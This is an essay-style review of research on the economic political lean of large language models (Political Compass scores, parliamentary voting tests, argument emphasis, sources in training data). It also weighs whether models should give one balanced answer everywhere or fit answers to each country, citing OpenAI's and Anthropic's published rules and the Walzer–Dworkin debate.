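The second round tested whether wording mattered by introducing each statement in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". Differences between models accounted for about 97 percent of the variance in Political Compass economic scores, and the introductions for about half of one percent. This is reassuring, but it does not address Röttger and colleagues' criticism, because the statements themselves never changed and the models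 always had to choose an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score also moved from −5.3 in the first round to −6.3 in the second, although the second prompt only added the introduction.

### Votes on real motions in three parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on thousands of motions that Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties had voted on, instead of the few dozen selected statements in a questionnaire. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language, and told each model to vote "for" or "against". In the Spanish test, models could also abstain.

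The researchers then placed the models on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. Its economic scale runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and a separate scale covers social and cultural issues. To translate votes into positions, they fitted a regression to the parties, whose votes and ratings are both known, and applied it to the models. For the economic scale it amounts to

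$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \sum_i b_i\,(v_i - \bar{v}_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the model's vote on motion $i$ (1 for, −1 against), $\bar{v}_i$ is the parties' average vote on it, $\bar{y}$ is the parties' average economic position, and $b_i$ is the weight that the regression gives to the motion. When the researchers left out one party at a time, the votes recovered between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the expert ratings.

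| Country | Motions | Parties | Models' economic position | Parties close to the models overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 (2022–2024) | 15 | About 4 to 6 | On economics: D66, GroenLinks-PvdA, Volt |
| Norway | 10,584 (2018–2024) | 9 | Slightly left of the Dutch result | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens |
| Spain | 2,480 (2016–2025) | 10 | Slightly right of the other two | PSOE, ERC, Junts |

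These positions range from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the centre, although Chen and colleagues call them centre-left. The models appear further left when compared by how often they vote with each party. In the Netherlands they agreed most with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party, and least with the far-right PVV and FvD. In Norway they agreed most with Red, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain they also agreed most with the left-wing parties, and much less with the conservative PP and especially the far-right Vox.

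These agreement rates cover every topic, so they can't show where a model stands on economics. The economic score also reflects other topics. A motion on immigration can have a weight $b_i$ in the formula like any other motion, because parties that agree about taxes often agree about immigration too.

The formula can also make a model look more moderate than it is. If a model votes at random, its votes average zero and its expected score is the same fixed number whatever its views. Partly random voting moves the expected score part of the way toward that number. Several of the models were small and their votes were uncertain, so some of their apparent moderation may be noise.

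The models differed little. Chen and colleagues describe a tight cluster in each country and discuss the models as a group. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini voted with near-total certainty and were clearly centre-left, while Llama 2 7B was less certain and its positions were more spread out. NorskGPT, built for Norwegian, and Aguila-7B, used in the Spanish test, followed the general pattern. Rephrasing the instruction sometimes flipped the smaller models' votes but did not change the overall pattern.

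Adding a party's name to a motion mattered more. Most models became less likely to support the same text when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, and the effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini. Someone in Oslo who asks about a tax cut and says the Conservatives proposed it may therefore get a less favourable answer than someone who doesn't mention the party.

In a Swiss test, Haller and colleagues showed a model 60 answers from an elected politician, asked it to predict the politician's next answer, and repeated this for 192 politicians. They defined bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said yes. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, the bias was 2.1 points on a statement about the free market and −0.9 on one about redistribution, both within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 overestimated agreement with both, by 29 and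 19 points. Politicians on both the left and the right usually agree with one of these statements and disagree with the other, so this looks more like a general tendency to predict "yes" than an economic view. The larger model can predict other people's economic opinions with little bias, but its own default answers could still favor either side.

### Emphasis in ordinary written answers

People usually ask models to explain an issue rather than take a side, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, studied how much emphasis each side receives when a model answers freely. They put neutral questions on 28 topics to eight models, with word limits ranging from 50 words to no limit, and analysed 6,645 answers. Only nine of the topics bear on the economic axis. For those nine, a professional debater wrote 41 left-wing and 36 right-wing arguments, and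 another model recorded which arguments each answer used and how many words it devoted to them.

A tilt score summarizes each model's emphasis, with positive numbers meaning left. A model that treated all the arguments alike would score 0.063, because the list contains slightly more left-wing arguments. The models averaged 0.18 for the arguments they kept when they had to be brief, and 0.31 for the space they gave arguments in longer answers. All eight scored above 0.063 on both measures. Grok 4 scored lowest on both, at 0.09 and 0.16, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second lowest on the first, at 0.12. GPT-4o scored highest on space, at 0.44. By a simpler count of the arguments included, Grok 4 was slightly to the right of even treatment.

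The models also lean slightly left in the order of their arguments. On average, the first argument in an economic answer was left-wing 57 percent of the time, ranging from 52 percent for Grok 4 to 61 percent for GPT-4o. *The Neutral Mask* found balance on every prompt, which can be consistent with this lean because an answer can cover both sides and still give one of them more space.

More emphasis on left-wing arguments may be justified on some of the nine topics if those arguments have better evidence behind them, but Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not assess whether any argument was sound. Their results also suggest that a forced-choice score is a poor guide to how a model writes. GPT-4o leans less to the left than most models on the Political Compass but gave left-wing economic arguments the most space of the eight models, although Grok 4 leans left the least by both methods.

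### Where the lean may come from

Ceron and colleagues compared training text with models' answers, using statements from voting quizzes in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. They asked each model for its view of every statement 2,160 times, using paraphrases, negations and different instructions. A model scored near 1 or −1 if it consistently took the same side.

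Overall, the models supported an expanded welfare state. They opposed "liberal economic policy" (in the European sense of freer markets) and "restrictive financial policy". The documents themselves leaned the same way in every dataset, both before and after the models were turned into assistants.

This makes it unlikely that the lean comes entirely from the makers' later training. The raw version of OLMo 3, the only model whose data the researchers could trace from start to finish, already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though less strongly. Later training may still amplify the lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in OLMo's example answers and by more than four to one in its preference data, a much greater imbalance than in the original training text. These datasets were more strongly in favour of welfare than the original text, but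 the original text was more one-sided on liberal economic policy.

Sakhawat and colleagues compared raw and finished versions of Llama 3, and their results suggest that later training plays a larger role. The 70-billion-parameter version moved from −0.5 to −4.2 on the Political Compass economic scale, while the 8-billion-parameter version moved only from −0.6 to −1.0. But raw models are bad at following instructions, which may partly explain why they scored near the centre.

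Neither study isolates a cause. A direct test would be to train the same model on two versions of the text that differ only in their economic content. It's also unclear why the text leans left on these issues. Right-leaning documents often discussed markets and taxation, so a lack of conservative writing about economics doesn't fully explain the lean.

### Models from different regions

If web text were the only influence on models, those from different countries would differ mainly because they were trained on different text. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences without asking models for their opinions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, each model rated how positive or negative its own description was. The researchers had tagged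 the figures with labels such as "free market", "nationalisation" and "Marxism", and compared the average ratings for each label.

Models made in Western countries were less favourable to figures linked to nationalisation, protectionism and Marxism than models made in Russia were. Americans are also less favourable to state ownership than Russians are. Western models can be relatively critical of nationalisers and still lean left on the Political Compass, because a supporter of a generous welfare state need not want the government to own steel mills, and because the ratings only compare models with each other.

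Buyl and colleagues found that models prompted in Arabic, including American ones, described advocates of the free market relatively favourably. Only two of the models, Jais and Silma, came from Arabic-speaking countries, and the paper does not list free-market advocates among the figures these two favoured. The result therefore does not show that developers in Arabic-speaking countries make models that favour the free market.

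Models from the same country also differed. Baidu's model was more favourable than other Chinese models to figures linked to economic strategy and central planning, while Alibaba's was more favourable to those linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

The economic labels measure economic views imperfectly because many of the figures have several labels. A Soviet leader counts toward both "Marxism" and "Russia/USSR", so a model may rate him highly for reasons unrelated to ownership. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 55 percent of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism rather than along economic lines. Buyl and colleagues did not investigate whether the regional differences came from the choice of text, later training or deliberate policy.

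### Direction, size and untested models

It is fairly well established that models up to 2025 lean left, because methods with different weaknesses give the same result. For example, a model's habit of agreeing with statements could distort its questionnaire results, but would not make it begin an answer in its own words with a left-wing argument.

The size of the lean is much less certain. The Political Compass, the Chapel Hill scale and the tilt in emphasis have no common unit, and zero on the Political Compass is not the middle of public opinion in any country. A score of −3.7 therefore doesn't show how far the average model is from the public in Norway, Hungary or the United States. The parliamentary votes come closest to a local standard, but they cover only three countries and only small or old models.

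The newest models with separate economic results are three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, and Google's small Gemma 4. For the main American product lines, the most recent results are for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. None of these studies gives an economic score for the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Older models' scores may not predict theirs well, since xAI's score changed so much between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

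## The case for one balanced answer everywhere

Every model has some default, and most of the defaults that researchers have measured lean left on economics. One remedy is to aim for no lean. People in Oslo, Houston and Budapest who ask whether government should reduce the gap between rich and poor would all get the main arguments on each side, put equally well, and no verdict. The facts could still be local, since Norway taxes wealth every year and the US federal government does not, but the model would treat the two sides the same way everywhere.

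### Why leave the verdict to the user

Answers to questions about redistribution depend partly on how much someone values equality, liberty or security, and people know their own priorities better than a model does. To judge the top tax rate, a model has to assume a set of priorities, often without stating them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that decides for itself what its users truly want or how society should develop. Such a model replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. That warning is about how a model should interpret people's intentions in general, but it applies to tax policy too.

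Another reason to give one balanced answer is to keep users' trust. Supporters of every party use the same product for homework, medical questions and tax returns. If conservatives decide it is a left-wing product, they may stop believing its answers about vaccines, or move to a rival that flatters them. Some evidence suggests that people like the idea of an objective model. When OpenAI compared the public's preferences with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the company's rules, the two agreed about 80 percent of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. But political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered, so people may support the principle and still dislike particular answers.

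The most serious worry is that a few AI firms could gain too much power over voters. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI to become the main way people learn about the world, including politics, and argues that it will inevitably influence their views. Newspapers also influence views, but a country's newspapers usually lean different ways and partly offset each other. Most tested AI models lean the same way on economics, so a few firms could push voters in dozens of countries in the same direction at once, and most of those voters have no say over the firms.

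If the model gives everyone the same balanced answer, it also doesn't have to guess users' views from their country. Most disagreement about the state and the market is within countries, so a model that assumed a Hungarian user wanted a bigger state would often be wrong.

Broadcasters and civil servants already work under similar norms. Ofcom, the British media regulator, requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with "due impartiality", which resembles balanced coverage but does not mean equal time for every view. The duty of British civil servants resembles even-handedness, since they must serve governments of different parties equally well and may draft a tax rise for one minister and a tax cut for the next. The comparison with AI is weaker because Ofcom can punish a broadcaster that breaks the rules, while an AI company mostly checks itself. British broadcasters also have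 to be impartial about only one country's politics, while AI models answer questions about many countries.

### From the liberal state to a private company

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for this kind of restraint in *Political Liberalism* (1993). People who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex, their experiences differ and their values conflict. Yet the state forces them all to obey the same laws. Rawls argued that this is legitimate only if the state can justify the basic terms of political life with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this *public reason*. By his standard, a government minister can defend freedom of worship by appealing to equal citizenship, which a Catholic and an atheist can both accept, but should not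 base the case on one church's doctrine.

A defender of the balanced default can make a similar argument. Reasonable people disagree about redistribution, a body with power over all of them should not use it to promote one side's outlook, and the maker of a widely used model has such power. But Rawls's own conclusions don't extend that far. He applied public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and said that much tax legislation falls outside them. He counted a guaranteed social minimum as an essential, but not the exact top rate of tax. Public reason also limits the reasons that can justify a law, but doesn't create a duty to present both sides. Rawls himself defended a strongly egalitarian view of how a society should distribute income.

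The larger difference is between states and companies. An openly socialist or libertarian chatbot would be more like a political magazine than a government ministry, because a company can't fine or imprison people who reject its model's views. Rawls also left churches, universities and other associations free to argue from their own doctrines.

So the argument needs an extra premise about the company's position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) nearly supplies one. It explains the company's reluctance to impose fixed rules by saying that AI will probably become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure. People expect a telephone company to connect calls for every party, even though it is private. Whether AI models are similar depends on how many good ones there are, how easily people can switch, and whether they can tell which way a model leans. If there were many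 models with declared leanings, there would be less reason for each to be neutral.

A simpler argument is that a company that promises objectivity is obliged to provide it. This doesn't depend on any claim about infrastructure, but it doesn't apply to a company that openly advertises a point of view.

### OpenAI's rule applied to taxing the rich

OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, and one of its examples is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI wants its models to answer questions about taxation with the pros and cons and no built-in stance. The models also shouldn't steer people by stressing some perspectives and leaving out others.

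A balanced answer on whether to raise taxes on the rich might begin with the case for an increase, which could pay for public services, narrow the gap between rich and poor, and place the burden on those most able to bear it. The case against would be that higher taxes can discourage work and investment, that some of the rich will avoid them, and that people have a claim to what they earn. The answer could add that the likely revenue depends on the tax and the country, and ask whether the user means a tax on income or on wealth. An answer that said yes because inequality is harmful would break the rule, even if everything it said about inequality were true.

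The rule narrows the range of acceptable answers, but the writer of the balanced version still has to choose among them. The writer must decide which side's case comes first. The question mentions only an increase, so the writer must also decide whether to include the view that taxes on the rich should fall. "The wealthy" could mean the top tenth or a few hundred billionaires, and the arguments about tax avoidance differ a lot between the two groups.

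OpenAI also specifies who can change the default. Its rules have five levels of authority: "root", which nobody can override, then system, developer, user and "guideline". Context alone can override a guideline, so in OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is a user-level default, and OpenAI says that only an explicit instruction can override it, because a change of stance should be visible and not "quietly drift". A Texan who asks for a speech in favour of a flat tax should therefore get one, but a Texan who mentions voting Republican and then asks whether a flat tax is a good idea should get both sides. In ChatGPT, local adaptation can't override the default either, except to comply with the law.

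OpenAI has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This would rule out a hidden instruction to favour one side on taxes. Outside developers have more freedom, so a think tank could build a chatbot on OpenAI's model that argues for lower taxes. According to Maginative, though, the think tank may not pretend that the chatbot is neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

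OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded questions such as "Why do the rich pay no tax?" The current version, dated 29 October 2026 and described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency, and keeps the objectivity default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish from what they seem to want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, gives the same account. Mowshowitz judges the new version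 similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

Models don't always follow their developers' published principles. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models for compliance, mainly using a model from each developer to judge that developer's models. GPT-4.1 complied 79 percent of the time on average but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is old now, but OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its principles either.

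### Anthropic's professional reticence

Anthropic has similar aims but explains them differently. Under its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should give balanced information on political questions and use neutral terms instead of loaded ones. It should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and should generally keep its own opinions on contested political issues to itself, as professionals who deal with the public usually do. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

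Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's document. The two approaches should usually give someone asking about a wealth tax much the same answer, but they may differ in cases that no rule covers. A model that has learned the habits of a good civil servant might handle such a case better, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had broken a rule.

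### How the companies test for bias

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. A Claude model compared the two responses for depth, effort and quality. For the models that appear in both studies, the table shows these results beside the economic scores that Sakhawat and colleagues found with the Political Compass.

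| Model | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Political Compass economic score (−10 left, 10 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | −6.5 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | |
| GPT-5 | 89% | −5.4 |
| Llama 4 | 66% | −4.2 (Maverick version) |

The top four models are within three points of each other, so their order means little. Anthropic graded its own products with its own model, although two competitors scored higher. When Phan and colleagues applied a stricter standard that looked for subtler asymmetries of rhetoric, no leading model scored above 50 percent. A model that scores 95 percent therefore puts similar work into both sides by Anthropic's criteria, but its rhetoric could still favour one of them.

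Anthropic's test mainly covers American politics. A model could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still do worse with Norway's wealth tax debate, which its training data probably covers much less.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer on its own. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural issues. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The charged conservative question on immigration begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking scores every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias. The table gives invented examples of how each kind might appear in an answer about taxing the rich.

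| Kind of bias | What the grader penalises | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting the user's phrase "fair share" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's political slant | "Yes, the rich are bleeding the country dry" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the top rate should be higher" |
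| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view or omitting others, when the user hasn't asked for one side | Four arguments for a tax rise and one against |
| Political refusal | Declining without a valid reason | "I can't discuss taxes" |

A model loses points on this test if it expresses a well-argued opinion or refuses to discuss the subject. The test therefore measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's idea of a good answer, and someone who thinks models should give their best judgement would reject part of the scoring.

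OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The worst-case bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. GPT-5 Thinking was both a tested model and the grader, so any slant it does not detect in its own answers would go unpenalised.

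OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, which keeps the figure low. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 1 percent of the political ones.

The questions were in American English. OpenAI says early results indicate that the main kinds of bias are "consistent across regions", and concludes that the framework works globally. The same categories of bias may plausibly apply everywhere, since a model can omit one side's arguments in Hungarian as easily as in English. But models could still be less balanced in some countries than in others, and a grader might not recognise which views a fair Hungarian answer should include. OpenAI published no scores by country with the claim.

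Both companies' results are for 2025 models. According to its release notes, OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o and the two tested GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The status quo

Critics of neutrality often say it favours the status quo. Someone who reads a balanced answer and stays undecided will probably do nothing, so existing law will stand. This effect is real, but its direction varies by country. Indecision about a wealth tax helps to preserve the one Norway has and makes the United States less likely to introduce one.

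Rawls conceded a version of this point. He thought a state could not practicably affect every outlook equally, and asked only that it not aim to favour one. Critics can fairly answer that good intentions do little for people whom present arrangements treat badly. A developer can reduce the problem by having the model treat current policy as one option among several, with drawbacks of its own and the same need for justification. If the model leaned against the status quo, the developer would have to decide which countries' arrangements should change and in which direction, and the balanced default is meant to keep developers from making that decision.

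### Leaning when forced to choose

A model that leans strongly left on a questionnaire can evidently still write good essays for both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were almost equally even-handed in Anthropic's test, although Gemini's economic score was about six points further left.

A supporter of the balanced default can reply that this lean is harmless as long as nobody asks the model to choose. Judges have political opinions too, and people mostly care whether those opinions affect their rulings. This reply works best when the model can set out both cases and stop there. Even then, some of the lean can affect its answers, since Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that models gave left-wing economic arguments somewhat more space when answering neutral questions.

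The reply is much weaker for delegated work. Suppose a town council asks a model to cut 5 percent from its budget and draft the result. The model has to decide whether the library or the business grants lose money, so it can't just present both sides, and a preference that never showed in its essays could affect that choice. It could ask the council for its priorities first, or prepare two budgets, but a model that makes hundreds of small decisions can't stop to ask about each. Neither company's test includes this kind of work.

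### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they argue that developers can approximate it at three levels. A single answer can avoid the issue, present a range of reasonable views or disclose its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike or reflect each user's own views. A market can offer models with different leanings, so that no single one dominates. The balanced default combines a range of views in each answer with the same treatment for every user. It can be more or less neutral, just as a survey sample can be more or less representative without being perfect.

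Developers need a measure to compare approximations. Stray proposes *maximum equal approval*, under which as many people as possible on each side, and the same percentage of each side, should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective. Stray rejects several obvious alternatives. Training a model to have no effect on people's beliefs would give it an incentive to lie whenever the truth might change their minds. Accuracy is not enough because a selection of true facts can mislead. Stray also considers "objectivity", OpenAI's preferred word, too incoherent to be useful.

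Developers could test this with surveys. Let $L(a)$ be the share of people on the left who say that answer $a$ includes their view fairly, and $R(a)$ the share on the right. The best answer is then

$$a^* = \arg\max_a L(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(a) = R(a)$$

Suppose 85 percent of the left and 45 percent of the right approve of one answer on taxing the rich, 70 percent of each side approve of a second, and 82 percent of the left and 74 percent of the right approve of a third (all invented figures). Only the second meets the equality condition. But more people on both sides approve of the third, and Stray's other description of the goal, the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, would favour it. A developer would have to decide how much inequality of approval to tolerate.

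People don't have to agree with an answer to approve of it in this sense. A libertarian can dislike wealth taxes and still say that an answer stated the libertarian case fairly. The measure therefore needs no neutral point outside politics, which is its main advantage over asking a grader whether an answer is objective. But partisans may withhold approval from any answer that makes their opponents look reasonable, and may approve of a false claim that helps their own side. Stray admits that the method won't always give an ideal result and defends it as "an essential democratic default" for cases where nobody knows better. Someone must also decide who the sides are before the survey begins, and the sides may differ between Houston and Oslo.

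## The case for fitting the answer to the country

The question "Should health care be publicly funded?" is more contested in the United States than in Norway. Norwegian taxes already pay for most health care, so Norwegians argue mainly about waiting times, patient charges and how much work to give private clinics. In the United States, the largest public programmes cover older people and many of the poor, and Americans still argue about whether government should insure everyone. An answer split evenly between public and private funding would suit a user in Houston fairly well, but for a user in Oslo, half of it would defend a position that few people there hold.

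### Four kinds of localisation

People who recommend fitting the answer to the country may want to change any of four things. The table outlines how each change would affect the answer about health care.

| What changes | In the United States | In Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | American English, and American names for things | Norwegian, and the everyday Norwegian words for the health service |
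| Law and facts | Medicare for older people, Medicaid for many of the poor, private insurance for most others | A tax-funded system in which patients pay charges up to a yearly limit |
| Which views count as mainstream | One public insurer for everyone, a public-private mix, or a smaller role for government | Public funding, with disagreement about private clinics, charges and queues |
| Which view the model endorses | Whatever most Americans favour, if such a view exists | Yes, health care should be publicly funded |

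Few people object to adapting an answer's language and facts to the country. An answer that described Norwegian hospitals as if they billed private insurers would be wrong. But even word choice can tilt an answer, as the American reaction to the word "welfare" shows.

The real disagreement is about mainstream views and endorsement, and it's easy to slide from one into the other. The ISSP figures show much broader support for government health care in Norway than in the United States. A model that reports those figures is giving local facts. If it uses them to decide which arguments to include, it is localising the mainstream, and if it concludes that Norway should keep public funding because Norwegians want it, it is localising the endorsement. But an answer that leaves out the case for private funding may give a Norwegian reader much the same impression as one that openly endorses public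 funding.

### Self-government, imposition and usefulness

Supporters of localisation start with the principle of self-government. How much a country taxes and what it provides are among the main things its elections decide. Norwegians pay for their hospitals, vote on them and have to use them, and a company in San Francisco does not. They conclude that a foreign company should not tell Norwegians whether they decided well.

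They also see a foreign default as a form of cultural imposition, even when it is polite and balanced. A model can import American politics just by treating the two sides of the American debate as the two sides of every debate. The earlier finding that ChatGPT focused mostly on American views when nobody had named a country is some evidence that this happens. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example of a cruder imposition. A user asks what a jirga is (a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan), and the unacceptable answer adds that modern courts should probably replace it. The acceptable answer explains why communities value jirgas and also mentions the criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights.

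Governments make this argument too. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), they consistently ask for "sovereign AI" that they can help to build, not only translation. Few of them could build a leading model alone. Ivo Visak, who runs Estonia's programme for AI in schools, argues in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that if Estonians don't steer AI themselves, the market and private companies will do it for them. That is a position on a state-versus-market question about AI itself. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the United Arab Emirates has spent years trying to develop models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture and values.

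The least controversial argument is that answers fitted to the country are more useful. Visak gives the example of a student in distress in Estonia, who needs the local emergency number, 112, and local youth services, and isn't helped by advice to call 911. A Norwegian who asks whether private health insurance is worth buying needs to know what the public system already covers. People who favor giving the same balanced answer everywhere can accept both examples, because they only require local facts.

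The arguments from self-government and imposition would justify more, but perhaps less than their supporters want. If Norwegians have the right to decide how they fund hospitals, they also have the right to argue about it and change their minds. A model that told every Norwegian that public funding is right would be siding with the view that is already winning. Both arguments give a foreign company good reason to withhold its own verdict, but much weaker reason to deliver the local one.

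### Walzer and Dworkin on shared meanings

A stronger defence of local verdicts would have to show that local understandings help to determine what is just. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued this in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). On his view, as Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice*, people create goods together and give them shared meanings. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a means of hospitality. Walzer held that once we know what a good means to the people who have it, we know how they ought to distribute it. Since meanings differ between societies, just distributions differ too.

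In Walzer's account, each kind of good in a society has its own "sphere" and its own principle of distribution. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified. It is unjust to use one good to get another whose meaning is unrelated, such as money to get public office. Some people may still be much richer than others, but they don't dominate everyone else if their wealth can't get them better medical care, more votes or a judge's favour. Walzer called this condition *complex equality*.

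In the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was winning elections on a promise to cut welfare spending, Walzer applied the theory to American health care and concluded that the United States should provide it according to need, probably through a national health service. Walzer based the argument on deeper commitments that he believed Americans shared, to health and a long life, and on the fact that they already paid for some people's care out of public money, rather than on what most of them thought about insurance. A model that followed Walzer's method might therefore tell a user in Houston that Americans' own values require a national health service, which many Americans would dispute, while a model that matched its answers to public opinion would say something very different.

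The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the theory in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. His main objection was that Americans have no shared understanding of the kind Walzer needed. They fund medical research and some care for the old and the poor, but they also let the middle classes buy much better care than the poor receive, and both facts are part of what medicine means in America. He argued that if justice means following shared understandings, people who lack them have nothing to be right or wrong about, and their politics is only a struggle between selfish interests. Dworkin called justice "our critic not our mirror" and added that Americans do share one practice, which is asking whether their settled arrangements are fair.

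Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July by separating two kinds of disagreement. People within one tradition may interpret its meanings differently, as Americans do when they argue about affirmative action. Walzer thought such arguments confirm that a shared meaning exists, because both sides appeal to it. People from radically different traditions who have to live in one state need a political compromise. Even then, Walzer said, a critic can object to distributions that are "imposed, rather than negotiated".

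Walzer borrowed an idea from Dworkin to show how one interpretation can be better than another. Dworkin had imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who decides hard cases by finding the principles that underlie a community's laws. Walzer proposed that social critics look in the same way for the principles that underlie their society's customs and institutions.

Dworkin answered that this gave the game away. American practice on medicine fits at least three readings:

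- medicine belongs to the market, and the public programmes are mistakes;
- medicine belongs to need, and the privileges of the rich are mistakes;
- justice requires roughly the existing mixture.

When several readings fit the record about equally well, Hercules picks the one closest to what justice requires in the abstract. Walzer could not use that method without accepting a standard of justice that doesn't come from local convention.

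Dworkin's argument is stronger than Walzer's where a country is divided, as Americans are about health care. Norway seems to fit Walzer's argument better, since most Norwegians agree that government should provide care. But they disagree about more specific questions, such as whether the state should pay private clinics to shorten queues, and people are more likely to ask a model questions like these.

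Walzer's reply also helps a human critic more than it helps a model. Walzer was an American arguing with other Americans about what their commitments required, and they could argue back in the same magazines. A company that trained one contested reading of American values into a model would give that reading to millions of people in private conversations.

### Relativism, humility and democratic authority

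People can favour localisation for quite different reasons, and some of those reasons justify much more of it than others.

*Moral relativism* here means the view that an arrangement is just or unjust only by the standards of its own society. A relativist could have the model endorse public funding in Oslo and private insurance in a country whose people believed in it, and regard both answers as correct. Of the three grounds, only relativism straightforwardly supports changing the endorsement to suit the country. But relativists must also accept other conclusions. Dworkin pointed out that on Walzer's theory a caste system is just where the society's traditions accept it. In his reply, Walzer called this a very partial account of his view but did not address the point. OpenAI clearly doesn't start from relativism, because under the Model Spec models should say that slavery and genocide are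 wrong, whoever asks.

A developer with *humility* accepts that a right answer may exist but doubts that it knows what it is. Norwegians have decades of experience with tax-funded hospitals, and a humble developer would want the model to draw on what they have learned about queues, costs and the quality of care. This is a reason to include local facts and pay close attention to arguments that matter locally, but not to endorse the Norwegian majority's view, since the majority could be mistaken too. If anything, a developer who is unsure of the answer should want the model to include more foreign views, because another country may have tried something better. Humility therefore mostly supports balanced coverage.

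The argument from *democratic authority* is about who may decide, whether or not they decide well. A Norwegian who voted against higher health spending still has to pay the tax, but doesn't have to agree with the spending. By analogy, a model should respect Norwegian law and describe the system as one that Norwegians legitimately chose, without having to praise it. The argument might also let an elected parliament decide which views a model must cover, much as British law gives Ofcom its power over broadcasters. An elected government has an even stronger claim to set rules for a tutor in its own schools. The argument doesn't extend to an unelected government, though a relativist might defer to one if its people shared its values.

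### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has the most developed company policy on these questions. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres, funds for start-ups, and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, with an initial goal of ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted at the time that nobody knew how far the company would customise ChatGPT. The programme is still growing, and on 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile on public administration, civil servants' skills and local start-ups.

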